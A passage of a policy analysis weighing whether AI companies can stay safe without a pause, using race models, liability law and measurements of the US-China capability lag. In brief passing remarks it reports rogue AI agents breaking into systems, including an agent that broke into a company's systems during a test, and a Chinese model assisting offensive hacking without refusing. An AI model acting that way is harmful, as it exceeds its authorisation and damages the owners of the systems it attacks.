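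The damages needed for complete safety also rise steeply as the race gets closer, and a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose success would be worth $2 trillion to a company with $1 trillion in other assets. Bankruptcy limits D to 0.5, so if d is 0.2, a 20% chance of disaster remains no matter how much the court awards. If the victims had only a 50% chance of winning their case, the expected damages would halve and safety would fall to about 0.67.

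### When customers reward safety

Zuckerberg's strongest point is that safety can attract customers. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he counts trust and alignment among "the most important capabilities". If he is right, a company that spends time on safety partly makes up for the delay by gaining users and revenue. Armstrong and colleagues consider only how precautions slow a team down.

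The original model, without liability, can also allow for this. Let b be the fraction of the score lost to safety that customers make up for, so that a team's score becomes c − (1 − b)s. The follower then has to cut its safety by more to overtake, because each cut also loses it customers. The leader's safety becomes d/((1 − b)e). In the same example, b = 0.5 raises it from 0.4 to 0.8, and b = 0.6 makes it complete. Once b reaches 1, safety no longer lowers a team's score.

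How much customers reward safety depends on the kind of danger. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), by three researchers then at OpenAI, sets out when a market rewards safety. Companies need to know how safe their products are, and customers need to find out too, either before they buy or by seeing what goes wrong. Customers will then avoid unsafe products or pay less for them, and a careless company will lose its reputation.

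These conditions hold fairly well for faults that users can see, such as an agent buying from a fraudulent shop. Meta greatly reduced successful hijacking attacks on its models in 2026, as one would expect when b is high.

They hold much less well for rare disasters. Almost no user will notice a fault that does enormous harm once in ten million uses until the harm occurs. Customers can't inspect a complex model, just as airline passengers can't inspect the aircraft's software. They could wait and see which products fail, but Askell and colleagues point out that this exposes everyone to failures that may be irreversible. The company may not know about the fault either, and then it will spend too little on preventing it even if it means well.

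Customers have even less reason to reward safety measures that protect only other people. Askell and colleagues cite Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars with a possible brake fault. Defective brakes endanger pedestrians, who did not choose the car, but they also endanger the driver. Someone who uses an AI agent to cheat other people does not share the risk to the victims.

For harm during development, b is close to zero, because the model has no customers yet.

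If a company has a fixed amount to spend on safety, then the more customers reward the safety they can see, the stronger the company's reason to move people and computing power away from dangers customers can't see. Its product could become more trustworthy in everyday use while the chance of a disaster stayed the same or rose.

### What courts can make a company pay for

Liability could protect outsiders, whom customers have no reason to think about. In the United States, this liability comes mostly from tort law, which lets people sue over injuries that others cause them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls tort law the country's default way of governing frontier AI and says it almost certainly already applies to some of the harm these systems do. So Zuckerberg is right that companies face liability.

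Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is one of the strongest supporters of this approach, but he thinks present law is inadequate. He argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims. If so, a company could pay in full for every accident that reaches a court and still have too little reason to be careful.

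#### Proving negligence

Victims usually have to prove negligence, which means showing that the company failed to take a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. According to Weil's summary of his article, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, deciding not to build or deploy the system doesn't count as such a precaution under current law.

This is a serious gap in Zuckerberg's argument. Suppose a company tests a model thoroughly and uses every safeguard its competitors use, then goes ahead even though nobody understands the model well enough to make it safe. Its mistake was going ahead, and that is the one mistake for which a negligence claim is likely to fail. Fear of such claims should lead companies to test more and add safeguards, but gives them little reason to pause.

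Courts could make some of these cases easier. Ramakrishnan proposes in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that if a model's behaviour closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, victims should be able to take their case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This would clearly help a company whose systems an AI agent broke into during a test.

Weil prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, meaning uncommon ones that remain highly dangerous however careful people are. A court could decide that training an unpredictable and uncontrollable AI system is such an activity. A company could then no longer avoid liability by showing that it had been as careful as everyone else, so stopping would become one way to avoid paying.

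#### Harm too large to pay for

Strict liability does not help if the company can't pay. If a court awarded $10 million for each death, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, about 70 times what Meta plans to invest in 2026. No insurer would cover it, and after a bad enough catastrophe there might be no courts. Askell and colleagues similarly expected in 2019 that companies would give too little weight to catastrophes whose damages exceeded what they could pay.

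Weil proposes that courts charge companies for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, by adding punitive damages to the victim's compensation after a smaller accident. Suppose a company takes a shortcut that has a 10% chance of causing an accident costing $100 million and a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is also $100 million, but no court would ever collect it. If the smaller accident happened, a court could add $1 billion in punitive damages. At a 10% chance, that would raise the company's expected payment by $100 million, so it would face the full expected cost of its shortcut.

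The arithmetic is sound, but a court would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. The law would also have to change, because punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and no court has based them on harm that might have occurred but didn't. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes.

Weil's proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening before a catastrophe. In reply to a reader, he agreed that it would not work very well if company leaders expected few warnings before a catastrophe. He also saw a risk that companies would learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much to prevent the large ones.

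#### Insurers

Weil would also make companies carry liability insurance in amounts that increase with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A company could not train or deploy a model until an insurer agreed to cover it at a price the company could afford. This would be a conditional halt, because an insurer that doubted the company's safety could in effect stop the model even if the company's own managers were confident.

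It would also change the role of the outside evaluators whom Zuckerberg recommends. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) objects that evaluators have a conflict of interest if the developers choose them. An insurer, however, stands to lose its own money if it underestimates the danger.

The insurance market doesn't yet do this. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), brokers generally expect current policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far, but not catastrophes. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause unless the law makes them liable, since a company that faces no liability has little to insure.

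#### Side effects, and whether the law is fast enough

Stronger liability could discourage companies from investigating and disclosing new risks. Ramakrishnan expects the fear of lawsuits to have this effect, because a document showing that a company knew about a danger would help the people suing it. He doesn't think any change in liability rules can fully solve this. This is a particular problem for Zuckerberg's position, because a lab can slow down voluntarily only if it looks for reasons to.

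Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that strict liability can hurt the people it protects if it raises the cost of their insurance by more than the added safety is worth. The legal commentator Kevin Frazier fears that differing state rules would stifle innovation and put small developers at a disadvantage, though Weil disputes this in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). These arguments are stronger against liability for ordinary harm than against liability for catastrophes, which are hardly insurable anyway.

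The biggest problem with liability may be timing, because courts act after the harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recommends stronger liability but acknowledges that liability can't prevent every harm and needs regulation alongside it. Meta reached its August settlement over Facebook and Instagram more than a decade after it began running both. A company that expects to reach superintelligence within a few years may not worry much about a judgment that would come later. Courts also can't announce in advance how they will decide, whereas a legislature can pass a law before the first disaster.

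American lawmakers have begun proposing stronger liability for AI companies. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that in October Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, partly because of break-ins by rogue agents. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable, stop them from passing the cost to others by contract, and let victims sue for up to six years after discovering an injury.

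Zuckerberg's argument would be stronger if such laws were in force. Meta's position on them will be a good indication of how much the company wants the incentive he cites.

### Could companies slow down without an agreement?

The best theoretical support for Zuckerberg's wider claim comes from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms that care only about profit. Each firm continuously chooses how fast to advance and can see what the other does. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

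The firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high enough, the only stable outcome of the main kind studied is for tied firms to advance at the pace of safety research, even without a treaty or regulator. Each firm holds back because it would lose everything in a disaster and because it knows its rival would respond if it sped up.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two evenly matched firms prefer pacing together to racing together only if the risk of disaster exceeds the extra profit growth they would get from racing. If racing added 20 percentage points a year to both firms' profit growth compared with pacing, and the risk stayed constant once they raced ahead of safety research, they would prefer racing until the chance of disaster reached about 18% a year. Few members of the public would accept even a small fraction of that risk, but the firms in the model lose only their own profits in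 a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier to sustain if firms also count some of society's losses, which is what liability is meant to make them do.

At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both stable, and each firm does whatever it expects the other to do. A public agreement might therefore move both firms from racing to pacing, even without penalties. Zuckerberg's prominent refusal to coordinate could do damage by keeping them racing.

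Secrecy also makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, and so gains more by cheating. This supports the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan, provided that rivals learn what they find. Even where pacing is stable in the model, the leader waits while a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, so a company in Meta's position might keep racing.

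*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a bleaker result for companies that act alone. In the model, three laboratories each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. A laboratory that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning the commercial prize, but the whole industry bears the danger that its speed adds. The laboratories race through the critical period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the probability would fall to about 6%.

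Gan also calculates what happens if one laboratory alone slows to the speed the common rule would set. Its two rivals slow down a little, cutting the share they spend on research from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is about 27% of the reduction the common rule would bring.

Gan's model also casts doubt on a popular argument against pacing. Forlini reported the view that a slowdown is only as strong as its weakest link, so if Meta stays out there is effectively no slowdown. In the model, each laboratory adds its own share of the danger, so two careful companies should reduce the risk even if a third races, though by less than if all three slowed down.

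His results also give some idea of what Zuckerberg's pledge on computing power could achieve. Even if all three laboratories limited capability research to 10% of their computing power, the probability of catastrophe in his model would still be 52%, and at 5% it would be 40%. Both limits are far stricter than a promise to spend a "significant majority" on serving people.

One of Gan's findings supports Zuckerberg's older argument for openness. If every laboratory published its discoveries about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But real companies publish late and keep some research private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals, as Gan acknowledges.

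### How far to trust the race models

The models depend on assumptions that nobody has measured. Gan took the 75% risk and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He set the strength of competition so that laboratories would spend half their computing power on research, so his model can't show that companies are racing that fast. When he starts from a 25% risk instead, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, which is still a large improvement but one of far fewer percentage points. He describes his figures as illustrative.

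Gan also leaves out what customers pay for services, and he holds each laboratory's spending on safety fixed. That removes the mechanism Zuckerberg relies on, so the model isn't evidence against it. The model is better evidence about dangers that customers don't see, because the omission matters less there.

Another weakness is that many models assume safety improves at a rate nobody in the race can change. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists this among its limitations, along with the assumption of two identical competitors. Fudenberg and Koh also assume a fixed rate. If stronger models help researchers learn how to make AI safe, as LeCun and Amodei both believe in different ways, slowing down helps less than these models imply. If companies can choose to spend more on safety research, they can reduce the danger without slowing down.

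The models also give different results on openness between companies. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, because a team that knows a rival is close behind takes more risk. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes pacing harder. The results differ because teams in the older model choose their level of safety once, while firms in the newer one keep watching and responding to each other. AI companies release new systems every few months and study each other's results closely, so the newer model is probably the better guide on this point.

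A race also requires some advantage to coming first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that late entrants often do better, because they can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes, and they describe their analysis as one of more pessimistic scenarios. They also describe a race with no finish line, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead, and this has so far fit the AI industry better than a race with a single winner. A smaller advantage from winning makes e smaller and allows the leader to be safer.

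*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies this to two countries choosing between a race and a moratorium. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A country that races accepts a safety level of 0.85. If that number is the chance of avoiding disaster, and a disaster is worth 0, racing is worth at most 0.85, even with victory guaranteed. Two evenly matched countries that both stop can each expect 1 − W/2, which is more than 0.85 when W is below 0.3. Self-interest would then favour a moratorium, but only if both sides believe W is small. Judging by his remarks about short leads, Zuckerberg thinks it is large.

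Askell and colleagues think most people in companies care about more than profit, and they warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can become self-fulfilling. The employees' letter on pacing is some evidence for their view. But the models' results don't depend on greed. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, leaders take more risk the worse they think a rival's victory would be, so even a conscientious leader who thinks it would be dangerous takes more risk.

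The simplest objection is that other industries also reward speed, yet most of them don't abandon safety. Pharmaceutical companies, for example, gain a great deal from releasing a drug early, but they can't sell it until a regulator has approved it. Askell and colleagues suggest that such industries avoid a race to the bottom because markets, liability, self-regulation and outside regulation together make companies bear more of the cost of their failures. Zuckerberg relies on markets and liability and accepts some self-regulation, but he opposes an independent regulator for advanced models.

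## How much ground would a halt give China?

Eric Schmidt objected to the 2023 letter, saying a pause would "simply benefit China". His objection assumes that the American lead is too short to survive a pause and that China would carry on while American companies stopped. Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. If only American companies paused, a few weeks would use up part of that lead, and a year could use up all of it.

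### Measuring the lag

Researchers measure a capability lag by taking the best Chinese model, finding the last date when the best American model was no better, and counting the months since. The result depends on which tests they use and how close two scores must be to count as equal.

The most direct comparison of the two countries comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It treated scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, Chinese models lagged by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The lag reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

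That date allows a rough test of Schmidt's claim. A six-month pause that began with the letter in March 2023 would have ended in September, about eight months before any Chinese model passed GPT-4 on this index. Unless the pause had made Chinese laboratories much faster, the United States would still have been ahead when it ended. This evidence wasn't available when Schmidt made his claim in April 2023.

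Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed closed ones by four months on average between 1 January and 28 May 2026. This comparison is nearly the same as one between Chinese and American models, because almost all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed.

Edwards and Emberson used a generous test to arrive at a lag of four months. Every score has a margin of error, so they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. When they required its actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap is equivalent to almost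 seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9).

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It used a method from school examinations, treating models as students and tasks as questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI fitted these values to results in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. It scored 800 on CAISI's scale, while OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

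CAISI later tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released in June 2026. CAISI found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (July 2026). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

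That range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. In the network exercise, its model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not the best American model even then. So DeepSeek's lag on this exercise must have been more than seven months.

| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best US and Chinese models, 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 months on average |
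| Epoch AI | Best closed and open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models, overall | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about two months behind. CAISI put the gap at eight months, and most of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of mathematics contest problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A company can train for a test it has seen, and a test on which every good model scores near 100% cannot show whether one is much better than another.

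Chinese companies have strong reasons to do well on public tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of Z.ai's next model, says that scores on the best-known rankings directly affect the companies' share prices and help them raise capital. But it also says that many laboratories, not only Chinese ones, buy training data for benchmarks where they are behind. Edwards and Emberson think their own estimate may be too short, since open models tend to do worse on private tests.

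This helps explain why the headlines changed so much in 2026. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI had "all but erased" the American lead. Its evidence included a ranking of how well models build the visible parts of websites. When AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on exploiting real software flaws, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder.

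In October a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst, Robert Lea, put the US lead over China at a record low of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). He compared scores on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The 3% is a difference in scores, and even a small difference near the top of a test can take a long time to close.

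Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported the opposite, putting the possible lag at up to nine months. The best Chinese model then had 47 points on a ranking by the firm Artificial Analysis, and the best American one had 65. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* had reported a gap of only 3 points on the same firm's index earlier in the year, with GLM-5.3 on 60 and Claude Opus 5 on 63. Both countries had released newer models in between, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests. Neither headline is good evidence of a lasting trend.

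These estimates exclude models that companies withhold from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos and other American companies do for safety or commercial reasons. American companies' true lead is therefore probably longer than their lead in public models, although Chinese companies have unreleased models too.

### What a pause would cost

Suppose the United States leads by L months and stops for P months. Its rival keeps moving at a fraction r of the speed at which American companies were advancing before the pause. In P months the rival covers rP months' worth of progress, so the remaining lead is

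L − rP.

If the United States leads by four months and pauses for six, a rival moving at full speed (r = 1) ends up two months ahead (4 − 6 = −2). If the rival moves at half speed (r = 0.5), the United States is still one month ahead (4 − 3 = +1). If both sides stop, r is zero and the lead stays at four months.

A pause uses up the whole lead when P = L/r:

| American lead | Pause that erases it if r = 1 | If r = 0.5 | If r = 0.25 |
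|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months |

The formula also covers a slowdown. If American companies continue at a fraction s of their former speed, the lead becomes L − (r − s)P. A year at half speed shortens the lead by six months if the rival continues at full speed, as much as a complete stop for half a year would. If the rival can manage only half speed too, the lead does not change.

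This result allows a slightly longer slowdown than Amodei's rule. In a September essay quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Amodei says that the democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead without letting Chinese projects pull ahead. That is correct if r = 1, but if China is slower, the democracies can slow down by more.

### What sets the rival's speed

Chinese laboratories have on average advanced about as fast as American ones since 2023, or their lag would have grown steadily. But they did so while following American companies. If those companies stopped, the Chinese laboratories' speed would depend on chips, money, and how much they learn from American models.

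#### Chips

Export controls restrict China's access to the best chips, but Chinese companies have got around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in other Asian countries. Tom's Hardware says the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on such rentals in 2026. It cites a Reuters report that Z.ai postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Chinese chips are a poor substitute so far. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin can do 50 quadrillion when running a model.

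Lea, by contrast, thinks that Chinese researchers' skill at adapting models to domestic hardware casts doubt on how useful the controls are. But he relies on the same 3% gap on LiveBench, which is weak evidence about training the next generation of models. Qian, a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI who studies Chinese AI, considers chips and memory China's main limit. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that helps only if it has chips to power. She also doubts that a pause would send significant numbers of researchers to China. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

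A pause could weaken export controls on chips. If American laboratories bought fewer chips, Nvidia would have more reason to lobby for sales to China, which Huang already wants. More chips in China would raise r during the pause, when a low r matters most.

#### Learning from American models

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which is much cheaper than working out independently how to produce them. Many people in the industry believe that Chinese laboratories have relied on it, though several of those laboratories deny it. The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. That would make sense if American models refuse to answer the hacking questions a developer would need to ask to copy that skill.

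The more Chinese laboratories depend on American models, the less they gain from an American pause. They could keep learning from existing models until they caught up, but would then have to find new methods themselves. Suppose r is 1 until they catch up and 0.5 afterwards. If American laboratories paused with a four-month lead, Chinese laboratories would be one month ahead instead of two after six months, and four months ahead instead of eight after a year. So the simple formula probably exaggerates what China gains from a long pause, but it is about right for a short one.

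American companies can also lower r without a halt. In October, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble with such measures.

#### Money

CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, less than a thousandth of what Meta plans to invest in 2026. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and at that rate it would take about a decade to reach Meta's present level of investment. DeepSeek has raised billions, Axios reported. Lea expects the Chinese industry to stay unprofitable until perhaps 2030, because more than 1,100 language models compete on price in the domestic market.

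Money may still matter less than chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been funding but the ban on advanced chips. A company that cannot buy enough chips cannot make much use of extra money. But if American models stopped improving for a year, some buyers would switch to cheaper Chinese models that were nearly as good, and Chinese laboratories would have more to spend afterwards.

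### Would China join?

China already restricts AI companies, but mostly when they offer something to the public. Its Interim Measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a registered algorithm before a company offers the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion. They exempt research and development that does not reach the public, so they would not stop a training run. LeCun wanted a similar line between products and research. The measures do show that the Chinese government can make its companies wait for permission, which Washington so far cannot do.

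Chinese leaders have called for caution on AI but have not proposed halting its development. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver cannot safely accelerate without a working brake, and he warned against disorderly competition between countries. That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology could end up limited to a few countries and companies.

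Some Chinese scientists have gone further. The Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence. Neither runs a company that trains China's leading models. Among those companies, Zhipu signed the same Seoul commitments as Meta in 2024, but no Chinese company was among the twelve whose published safety policies METR compared in December 2025. The best evidence of restraint is Z.ai's decision, described in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk. Like Meta's Muse delay, this postponed the model's release but not its development.

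On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Reuters. Beijing's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The announcements set no limit on training, so they are evidence that China will discuss the dangers of AI but not that it will slow development because of them.

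Beijing would also have a good reason to refuse a simple freeze. If both sides stopped, China would remain behind the United States for as long as the pause lasted. A ceiling on capability would suit China's leaders better because Chinese laboratories could keep working until they reached it. They might also ask for chips in return, which would conflict with the export controls that Amodei wants to keep.

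The premise that China would not join a pause also leaves out the US government's position. Trump had rejected Amodei's proposal, and as of autumn 2026 the lack of support for a joint pause was at least as clear in Washington as in Beijing.

### Could anyone check?

Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, which few companies can make, so inspectors could count them. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a scheme in which each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights in its memory. The company would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would later check that the records could have produced the saved weights. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could secretly assemble a large number.

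In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) identified six ways to check compliance that would not all fail together, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to chips, and programmes to protect whistleblowers. They thought states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI work, but that the methods still needed research and development. A government that wanted a verified pause would have to begin that work well before the pause.

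Changes in training make a halt harder to verify. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, the stage in which developers improve a model after its first long run on text, will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024. Much post-training consists of a model answering questions and learning from the results, which looks a lot like serving customers to someone watching only the power supply. A rule against very large initial runs would not cover it.

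But verification does not have to be perfect, because a lead gives the leader time to discover cheating. If both countries stopped while the United States was four months ahead, and China secretly kept a small project going at a fifth of the former American speed, it would need 20 months to catch up (4 ÷ 0.2). Inspectors could take a year to find the project and still be in time. China would have no such margin if the United States cheated, so it would probably ask for stricter inspections than Washington needed.

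### Which versions the measurements support

The measurements best support the argument from China against a long pause by American companies alone. If Chinese laboratories kept their recent speed, a year's halt would erase every lead in the first table. At half that speed, a four-month American lead would become a two-month deficit, a six-month lead would disappear, and an eight-month lead would shrink to two months. Kimi K3 helped with exploit development and offensive hacking without refusing, so whoever overtook the American companies might have weaker safeguards.

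The case against a short pause is much weaker. If the lead is four to eight months, the one-month delay that worried Zuckerberg in August would still leave a lead of at least three months. Most of the measurements in the table also show a lead of more than a few months, which is his own condition for taking longer.

The measurements give no reason to reject a joint pause that inspectors can check, and little reason to reject a slowdown that a chip shortage would force on China anyway.

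The lag also matters to defenders against cyberattacks. AISI calls it their preparation time, the period before models without safeguards can do what the best closed models do today. An American pause would not shorten that period, since Chinese laboratories would reach today's level at about the same time with or without one. A pause would delay the next generation of defensive tools, but also of attacks.

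The measurements cannot show how much harm a two-month Chinese lead would do. Someone who thinks even a brief disadvantage could decide a war will want a larger margin than someone worried about sales. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none of them had a clear answer. She warns that "get ahead first" could become "a permanent cudgel" against any limit on speed. Naming a number would help people decide how long a pause they could accept. For example, someone who wants to keep a lead of at least three months, and who expects China to move at full speed, could accept a one-month pause if the lead is now four months, or a five-month pause if it is eight.
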